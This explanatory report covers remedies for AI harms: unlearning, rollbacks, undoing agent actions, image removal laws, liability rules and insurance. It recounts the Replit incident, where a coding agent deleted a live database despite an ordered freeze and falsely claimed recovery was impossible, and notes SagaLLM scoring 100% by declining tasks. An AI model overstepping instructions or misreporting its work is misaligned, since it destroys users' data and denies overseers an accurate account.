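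Knowledge removed from a model by unlearning can even return by accident. Users often compress a model by rounding its parameters to run it on a cheaper computer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that models which retained 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning retained 83% after heavy rounding. Unlearning makes only small changes to the parameters, which rounding can erase.

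Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start seems to work much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with texts about biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. They could still use such information if somebody supplied it in a question.

Imperfect unlearning is less worrying for a hosted model, because the owner controls who can retrain or compress the model. For an open-weight model, it is close to useless against a determined attacker. Unlearning would also be the wrong tool in the dosing example, where the assistant needs to know about doses but sometimes gets them wrong.

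A regulator that wants certainty can order a company to delete the whole model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has done this several times when a company obtained the training data unlawfully.

| Company | Year | What it had done | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Used customers' photos to develop face recognition after misleading them about it | The face recognition models and algorithms |
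| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | Any models or algorithms built with the data |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

These FTC orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. Only the Rite Aid case was mainly about an AI system's harmful mistakes. In that case, the FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years.

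The models were fairly small, and a company could replace them. Ordering the deletion of a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because of a small fraction of its training data would be far more drastic. Unlearning would be a reasonable compromise if it worked reliably. For now, a regulator that accepted unlearning would be relying on a method that may only hide the data.

### When the deployer has pinned the faulty version

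In the dosing example, suppose the developer discovers that its March update causes overdoses and rolls it back within an hour. Customers whose software requests the model by its general name get the old version at once. But the deployer of the health assistant has pinned the March version, meaning its software requests that version by date, so the assistant keeps giving dangerous answers.

The update adds 12 dangerous answers and 0.6 injuries a day. After the developer discovers this, the extra harm depends on how long the deployer takes to switch.

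| What the deployer does | Time to the fix | Extra dangerous answers | Extra injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the general name | 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Has pinned, and tests the old version before switching | 14 days | 168 | 8.4 |
| Has pinned, and waits until the developer retires the March version | 60 days | 720 | 36 |

Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is sensible for an ordinary retirement but much too long when a model has a dangerous fault.

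The company had good reason to pin a version, because pinning protects a deployer from unannounced changes. If it had pinned the February version instead, the faulty update would never have reached its users. The developer could override the pin by redirecting requests to the old version, but that version might, for instance, write its answers in a form that the deployer's dose calculator misreads. Redirection would be much safer if the deployer had already tested a fallback version and told the developer which one to use.

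Meanwhile, the deployer can act on its own by screening new answers before anyone sees them. It could use the program that searched its logs for people to warn, which flags 95% of dangerous answers and 1% of safe ones.

| Correction | Dangerous answers a month | Injuries a month | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Filter only | 20 | 1 | 3,996 |
| Rollback only | 40 | 2 | 0 |
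| Filter and rollback | 2 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| No dosing answers at all | 0 | 0 | 399,600 |

The filter alone does better than the rollback because it also catches most of the errors the assistant was making before March. This assumes that the filter recognises the new errors as well as the old ones, which the deployer would need to check. The filter also blocks about 4,000 safe answers a month, or 1%, but the assistant could send the people who asked to a pharmacist. If the assistant refused all questions about doses, some of the 400,000 people would guess or ask a worse chatbot, so refusing is less safe than it looks in the table.

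The deployer should therefore turn on the filter the same day and switch versions as soon as it has tested the old one. The developer's contract could require customers to stop using a version within two days of a safety notice, after which the developer would redirect their requests. Even without a filter, that would limit the extra injuries after the notice to about one.

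## Undoing an AI system's actions and removing its output

Repairing a model does not undo the actions it has already taken. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files and the developer then rolls the model back, the files are still missing. Whether anyone can restore them depends mainly on what the agent did and what someone had saved beforehand.

Software engineers used snapshots and transaction logs to reverse mistakes long before AI agents existed. A snapshot is a copy of a whole file or database at one moment, and restoring it erases all changes made since, including good ones. A transaction log lists each change in order, so an engineer can reverse some changes and keep others.

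Other actions affect people or companies outside the system. A compensating action offsets the original without erasing it, as a refund does for a payment. A delay gives someone time to cancel an action before it becomes final. Gmail, for example, can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send".

### A file edit, a payment and an email

Suppose the deployer in the dosing example turns its health assistant into an agent. A parent asks it to work out a child's dose, add it to the family's shared medicine schedule, buy the medicine and email the instructions to the child's grandmother. The assistant gets the dose wrong and then carries out the other three tasks.

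| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the schedule | Yes, by restoring the old version | Nothing, if nobody has read or changed the schedule since |
| Pays a pharmacy $30 | Mostly, by cancelling the order for a refund | A fee, a wait for the money or a bottle already in the post |
| Emails the grandmother | Only before the email goes out | A correction may arrive after she has given the dose |

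Even the file edit is harder to reverse if the parent has since added another medicine to the schedule, because restoring the snapshot would delete the new entry. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this problem on small text files and found that restoring a snapshot always erased the later work. A merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one, preserved later edits if they were in different paragraphs from the agent's. Where the edits overlapped, a person had to decide what to keep.

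Recovery software usually works backwards through the log, since later actions may depend on earlier ones. Here it would deal with the email first, which is the most urgent correction because the grandmother could give the medicine at any moment, while the refund can wait. If the assistant had sent the email first, the software would deal with it last.

Delaying a suspect email would be safer than correcting it after it was sent. If all 400,000 dosing questions a month led to an email, and the deployer held back those its log-searching program flagged, it would hold about six an hour. A pharmacist on duty could check that many promptly, so a false alarm would only mean a short wait.

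### Research on undo for AI agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into AI agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check an agent's code before it runs. GoEX therefore lets the agent act first and lets the user reverse the action afterwards.

GoEX offers two ways to undo an agent's change to a database. It can hold the change open until the user approves it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may make other users wait. Or it can have a language model write a command that reverses the change, and test that command on a small mock database. This is more convenient, but the command may be wrong. GoEX treats a sent email as irreversible, so it limits the possible damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use.

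Research on AI agents still rarely includes ways to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects such as payments. Some newer systems concentrate on the agent's own workspace. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, returns the agent's working context and its environment to the same checkpoint, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

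*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses outside effects with a system that logs every action and pairs it with a compensating one, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When something fails, ordinary software uses the log to run the compensating actions, so recovery doesn't depend on the language model keeping track of what it did. The table compares RAC with a plain agent and with SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the recovery. Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, determine much of the cost.

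| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service: success | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Telecom service: success | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Telecom service: task actually completed | 1% | 2% | 99% |
| Telecom service: tokens | 49,000 | 100,000 | 176,000 |
| Cancel two flights after a third booking fails | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

An agent could succeed in the service tests by declining a task and leaving no unwanted changes behind. SagaLLM scored 100% in telecom this way while completing almost none of the tasks. RAC completed nearly all of them but used 3.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

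The flight test is the closest to a real undo, but three runs are too few to give a reliable rate. In a repeat with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. RAC also assumes that an action has no side effects if it can't find another action to compensate for it, so it could treat a sent email, which can't be reversed, as needing no reversal.

An agent may also not know whether its action went through. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated a connection that fails after a service has carried out a request but before the agent receives confirmation. An agent that tries again may pay twice. Across 2,880 pairs of trials, agents completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. With it, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried the request duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

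One simple precaution is for the agent to attach a unique reference to each request, so that the service ignores a second request with the same reference. Where services supported this, it raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers, but only three of the 12 kinds of task used such services. The main experiment used two small open-weight models, though Sah and colleagues also found a gap between ordinary competence and recovery in commercial models.

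Many actions have no good reversal. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115, or 57%, in the least reversible class. That share is rough and may be too low. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 rated the tool as less reversible.

They set three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone recorded its earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The email to the grandmother fails the third condition as soon as she reads it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that an undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so users don't assume that pressing undo has fixed everything.

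### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to The Greek Courier (2025).

Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had told him that a rollback would not work, Fortune (2025) reported. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the data, according to SFist (2025).

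Replit had said in its instructions that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out. It had also warned that a rollback discards everything done after the checkpoint. Lemkin probably lost little this way, since he had ordered a freeze on changes, but a busy shop could have lost a day's orders.

A user who believed the agent's false claim might have given up on data that still existed. Companies should show users the available backups on a screen that the agent doesn't control. The claim also seems to have persisted after the incident. An entry in OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent.

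Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and built a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change because it prevents the agent from reaching the live database and deleting it.

### Grok's sexualised images

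Replit's backup worked because the company controlled the only database that needed restoring. An image published by an AI system is harder to remove because anyone who sees it can copy it.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of real women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok publicly posted the results, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* says this happened over nine days.

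The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The non-profit used AI to help examine a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period, and classed 65% as sexualised. The sample is large enough for a good estimate, but the total depends heavily on what counts as sexualised.

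X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the restriction itself did not remove images already posted. Removal on this scale has to be largely automatic, because at one image a minute, reviewing 3 million images would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full-time for a year.

### How platforms match copies

Platforms find copies by comparing digital fingerprints called hashes. Changing one pixel of an image changes its ordinary hash, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar.

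A simple way to fingerprint a picture is to shrink it to a grid of 64 grey squares and record a 1 for each square lighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes few of the 64 digits. PDQ, a more advanced fingerprint from Meta, has 256 digits. Platforms commonly count two images as a match if at most 31 digits differ, while unrelated images differ in about 128.

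An adult who fears that an intimate image will spread can use StopNCII, a free service that calculates a fingerprint of the image on the person's own device, so the image never leaves it. Participating platforms receive the fingerprint and check it against what their users post. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of minors. The Record reported that the FTC has urged platforms to share fingerprints with both services.

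Heavily cropping or mirroring an image can stop its fingerprint from matching the original's. A new fake of the same person also has a new fingerprint, so matching works much better against copies of one image than against a chatbot that can keep producing new variations.

### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. A valid request must be signed and must identify the image, state that the person did not consent and give contact details. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

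The Act would not have covered all of Grok's images. Its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of someone in a bikini probably falls outside it.

An experiment on X before the duty began showed how much legal pressure can matter. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and had removed none of the others after three weeks. The experiment was small and covered one platform, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

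There is little evidence yet on whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the duty began and found some way to report fake nudes on all but Apple's. Outsiders can easily check that a reporting form exists, but that doesn't show how quickly the platform acts on reports.

The FTC opened a complaints website on 19 May. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to make people in photos appear undressed, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The letters were not formal findings that the sites had broken the law. In September the agency was still inviting complaints in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December it appears not to have announced any lawsuit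 under the removal rule or published any figures on compliance.

### Wrongful removals and missed copies

Platforms risk a large fine if they keep an illegal image but are immune if they remove a legal one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Indicator that this pushes platforms to "just remove it, remove it, remove it". Pfefferkorn worries that people will use false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech.

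Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* objects that the Act has no penalty for bad-faith removal requests and no required appeal for the person whose post is removed. US copyright law has both. Congress could add them without slowing removal, because a platform can hide an image at once and delete it only after the appeal period ends. The platform would have to store some real abuse images for longer, so access to them would need to be very limited.

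The Act also misses many copies. It requires "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, but *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (Orrick, 2026) notes that the meaning of this phrase is unclear. Victims can't report images in private groups they can't see, and some foreign sites will ignore requests. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Qiwei Li, who led the study of X, says victims still have to search for the images, report them and start again when they reappear elsewhere.

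Closing one site may move the activity to others. MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake sexual images, shut down in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared posts of such images on three other sites with posts in those sites' other pornographic categories. One site's deepfake forum gained about 737 more posts a week than expected, and a 4chan board where people request fakes gained about 3,294 more.

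The rise on the first site began before the vote, so the vote and the shutdown can't explain all of it. The study ended in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty took effect, so it can't show how well removal works. It is evidence, though, that the threat of the law did not deter these users.

### What nobody can undo

In the dosing example, the deployer can correct the 400 dangerous answers a month in users' saved conversations, but not a screenshot in a family group chat. If a child dies, the harm can't be reversed. People who are injured need medical treatment, and how well it works may depend on timing. Acetylcysteine, an antidote for paracetamol, almost always prevents serious liver damage if given within about eight hours of an overdose, but becomes less effective after that.

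A disclosed secret also can't be taken back, although its owner can sometimes make it useless, for example by changing a password that an agent emailed to a stranger. If the agent emailed a medical diagnosis instead, a stranger who read it would still know it after deleting the message.

Lost time cannot be returned either. Lemkin got the database back but not the hours spent recovering it, and Masad promised a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Money and acknowledgement are the only remedies for such losses. A refund and a public admission may be enough for a lost weekend, but a family whose child has died would need far more money and an honest account of what the assistant said and why.

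## Compensation through courts, settlements and insurance

People harmed by an AI system usually have to seek money from a company, in court or through a settlement. They can sue for negligence, arguing that the company was careless, or under product liability, arguing that its product was defective. Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means the company must pay for the harm its defective product caused even if it wasn't careless.

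| | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The company took less care than a reasonable one would have, and this caused a loss | The product was defective, and the defect caused a loss |
| In the dosing example | The deployer installed the March update without checking any doses | The assistant recommends dangerous doses more often than people are entitled to expect |
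| The company's likely reply | It tested as much as its competitors do | Every chatbot makes some mistakes |

### Where AI claims stall

A court needs some idea of what a reasonable AI company does before it can call one careless. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) points out that AI has few agreed standards to compare against. Claimants often also have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which is difficult when a developer, a deployer and a user each contributed to it. American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, which has kept it outside product liability.

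The AI company holds most of the evidence. American claimants can usually demand documents only after they sue, and by then the company may have deleted the conversation. Its terms of service may cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration. Those terms generally don't bind a third party who never accepted them, such as a child whose parent used the chatbot.

Users often share some of the blame, and how this affects their compensation depends on where they live. The table applies the state rules that Haykel describes to a $40,000 negligence claim. It leaves out South Dakota, which has its own rule.

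| Rule | Where it applies | User 10% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault defeats the claim | 4 states and Washington, DC | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault reduces the claim in proportion | 12 states | $36,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Fault of 50% defeats the claim | 10 states | $36,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Fault of 51% defeats the claim | 23 states | $36,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

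In most states, a company can therefore avoid paying anything by persuading a jury that the user should have checked the answer. But sharing the blame does not always protect the company. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Haykel notes that this was the first time a US jury had found a manufacturer liable for an Autopilot-related crash.

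Many losses are too small to sue over. Lawyers in American injury cases commonly take about a third of the payment, so a $600 claim would earn them $200. Jake Moffatt recovered about $600 from Air Canada, but he did so in a tribunal designed for people without lawyers, and his screenshot left little to dispute. Hiring an expert to test whether a model's update caused a mild overdose would probably cost more than the losses from the overdose.

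### Chatbot deaths in American courts

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death produced the first important ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims against Character Technologies, the maker of Character AI, go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Google, which had close ties to the company, remained a defendant.

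The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a trial, but no court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death, so the earlier ruling is of limited help to later claimants.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged negligence and product defects, including a failure to warn. They had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they had far better evidence than most people harmed by a chatbot. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

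Many more suits followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced three in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October. A state can seek penalties and changes to a product without proving each user's injury, but the penalties don't necessarily go to the people who were hurt.

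One of the new cases closely resembles the dosing example. Bowen Wan had epilepsy, and her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to the complaint, she cut her daily dose from 400 mg to zero, but no court has yet tested whether this reduction contributed to her death (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026)). People with epilepsy can have fatal seizures even while taking their medicine, so the family may find it harder to prove what caused her death than to prove what ChatGPT wrote.

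None of the suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether the company is legally responsible.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old law continues to cover earlier products.

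The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles a dispute by treating software as a product. Its recitals include AI systems that people use over the internet. A manufacturer is responsible for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the software. It cannot use its terms of service to avoid this liability. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

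Only some losses count.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An overdose, or a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes | Yes, although there may be nothing to pay if a free backup exists |
| A company's customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Money lost through a chatbot's wrong advice about a fare | No |
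| A job refused because of a biased hiring program | No |
| A leaked medical diagnosis | No, though data protection law may provide compensation |

The Directive removes the old law's €500 deduction from property damage claims, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, so even small claims qualify. But many of the most likely losses from AI agents are purely financial, and the Directive does not cover those. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear an AI agent's losses. Those clients would have to rely on contract law or negligence.

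Claimants usually have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They normally lose the right to sue ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

Most member states were not ready in late summer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, sorted all 27:

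| Progress in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Had draft legislation | 12, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden |
| Had taken first steps | 7, including Austria, France and Ireland |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since completed its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, who adds that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Sweden's new law was due to start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). A directive does not by itself give people rights against a private company, so someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to use the old law or seek compensation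 from the state for the delay.

Countries may also differ on a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defence in most cases, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's output. That could have helped people whose losses the product law doesn't cover, such as victims of a biased hiring program. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules.

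In October 2026, some members of the European Parliament asked for AI liability rules to be brought back. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI, and fines under it do not compensate injured people.

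### An overdose under the new rules

Suppose the deployer in the dosing example launches its health assistant in the EU in January 2027, and the faulty update follows on 1 March. A parent gives a child the dose the assistant recommends, and the child needs hospital treatment.

The family could sue the deployer as the manufacturer of the assistant and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component, the model. A court could make either company pay the full amount and leave the two to divide the cost. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions, such as a badly written system prompt. The parent's decision to trust the answer would probably not reduce the child's claim, because the Directive does not let a third party's conduct reduce what a manufacturer owes. If the parent had taken the overdose instead, the parent's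 carelessness could reduce the payment.

| What the family needs | What the Directive changes |
|---|---|
| Evidence | If the claim is plausible, the court orders the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If one refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective |
| Proof of a defect | The court presumes one if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
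| Proof of causation | Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any harm typical of that defect |
| Help with very technical questions | If proof is excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely |

The companies can try to rebut each presumption. The causation rule would help the family most, since an overdose is the typical result of advice to take too much medicine. Under the recitals, a claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without having to explain how an AI system works.

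The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company would not have to hand over a conversation that it had deleted after 30 days. The court could presume a defect if another law had required the company to keep logs, but the AI Act's rules on logs do not yet apply and may not cover the assistant. Without that presumption, the family would depend on a saved copy of the conversation.

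The deployer's best argument may be that the harm came from information, which the recitals say is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot that recommends too much medicine looks similar. But the new law probably covers the chatbot, because it is software that produces a new answer for each user, and the recitals name AI systems as products. No court has yet decided this under the new law.

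The deployer might also argue that no chatbot is perfect and that one dangerous answer in 10,000 is as safe as people can expect. That is much harder to argue after the update, when the rate is ten times as high. The deployer could still argue that a few of the injuries would have happened without the update, but a 90% chance that the update caused an injury should easily satisfy a court that asks only whether it probably did. The deployer also couldn't plausibly claim that the fault was impossible to discover, since checking a few thousand answers would probably have revealed it.

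### Anthropic's book settlement

The largest known compensation payment by an AI company went to authors and publishers. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million digital copies of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed that summer to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

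The judge withheld preliminary approval until the lawyers had produced a list of the books and a workable claim form. The lawyers compared the pirate libraries' catalogues with copyright records and removed duplicates. A book stayed on the list only if it had a standard book number, such as an ISBN, and its owner had registered the copyright in time. This left about 482,460 works. Authors could search for their titles online, and the lawyers used publishers' records to find and notify owners.

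| Feature | The book settlement |
|---|---|
| Fund | $1.5 billion |
| Works on the list | About 482,460 |
| Average per work before fees | About $3,100 |
| Average per work if lawyers received 20%, as they asked in December 2025 | About $2,500 |
| Deadline for claims | 30 March 2026 |
| Usual division for trade books | Half to the author and half to the publisher, unless their contract differs |

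Many class actions pay only a small part of the group they are meant to help. In 2019 the FTC reviewed 149 consumer settlements and found that, in the median case that required a claim, 9% of the people notified filed one. The book settlement had several advantages: authors had thousands of dollars at stake, their publishers and professional groups urged them to claim, and they could look up their titles on a public list.

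The authors also did not have to show that a pirated copy had cost them a sale, which would have been the hardest thing to prove. Copyright law lets a court award at least $750 for each infringed work without proof of the owner's loss. The settlement paid roughly four times that minimum. Authors whose books were never registered received nothing, even though Anthropic may have copied their work in the same way.

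Most AI harms come with no list of valid claims and no fixed amount to pay for each. In the dosing example, complete logs would let the deployer list the 1,000 people who receive a dangerous answer in the first two and a half months, but not identify the 50 who are injured. Each of the 50 would need medical records to support a claim, and their losses might range from a night in hospital to a lifetime of care. For a pirated book, by contrast, the claim required little more than the book's presence on the list.

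### Insurance and companies that cannot pay

A person who wins a court award can collect only what the company or its insurer can pay. No ordinary business insurance policy clearly covers a chatbot's bad medical advice.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible gap for the dosing errors |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to people and damage to property | May exclude professional advice or generative AI |
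| Professional liability | Clients' losses from bad advice or faulty services | Often excludes physical injuries |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computers | There was no breach or attack |

The gap in general liability cover grew in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add. The broadest removes cover for physical injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy. Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI errors, but a deployer could still lose its existing cover for AI harms at renewal without noticing.

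Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. They set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. They also rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few. But a faulty model update can injure the customers of hundreds of deployers in the same week.

Suppose the average injury in the dosing example costs €20,000. After two and a half months, the 50 injured people have lost a total of €1 million. If the deployer has no insurance and only €500,000, the injured people would recover at most half of their losses, and less after legal costs. Under the Directive, they could collect the rest from the developer. But if the deployer had built its assistant on a free model that nobody supplied commercially, there might be no second company to pay. The Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for people left unpaid,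 but does not require them to.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wants the largest developers to pay for catastrophes even if nobody can prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states published in July 2026, would apply when a developer's AI models caused any of the following:

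- at least 100 deaths within 12 months
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The bill treats frontier AI as American law treats blasting with explosives, as an activity that stays dangerous however carefully people do it. Victims would not have to argue over what reasonable care means for AI, and developers would have a reason to reduce risks that no regulator has thought of. The bill would also void contracts that make deployers cover a developer's liability under it. That seems fair, since a deployer usually can't inspect the model it buys.

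Critics of strict liability argue that it would slow innovation. A developer would pay for the disasters its models caused but receive only part of the benefit they brought, so it might hold back a model that did more good than harm. The bill's high thresholds weaken this objection, because everyday mistakes would remain under ordinary law, but they also exclude most victims. After the update, the health assistant injures 240 people a year, so two such assistants running on the same model would fall short of the threshold of 500. A third would bring the total to 720, and the developer would be liable for all of them if the injuries were serious enough.

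The objection about open models is stronger. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe involving a copy or modified version, even though it could not monitor or recall the copies. Some developers would probably stop releasing their most capable models, and a state court would struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer that kept releasing them. Supporters can reply that developers should be liable for such releases precisely because nobody can reverse them.

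Small firms face less risk from this bill than from most liability rules. It exempts deployers, and its suggested threshold would cover only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. A run that large costs far more than a small company could afford. A firm that only used such a developer's model would still face ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Liability beyond that amount neither pays victims nor gives the developer more reason to be careful. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, and it would be stronger if it did.

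Some legislators have proposed the opposite bargain, protecting companies from lawsuits in return for safety measures. Haykel describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a private body certified their safety practices. A federal proposal, the RISE Act, would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors use them, if the developers publish detailed documentation. Haykel warns that private certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. An injured patient would also lose a claim against the developer, the party most likely to be able to pay.

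## Compensation without proof of fault

No-fault funds compensate injured people without requiring them to prove carelessness or a defect, but claimants usually give up some or all of their right to sue in return. A fund still has to decide what caused each injury, and its rules on causation largely determine how many people it pays.

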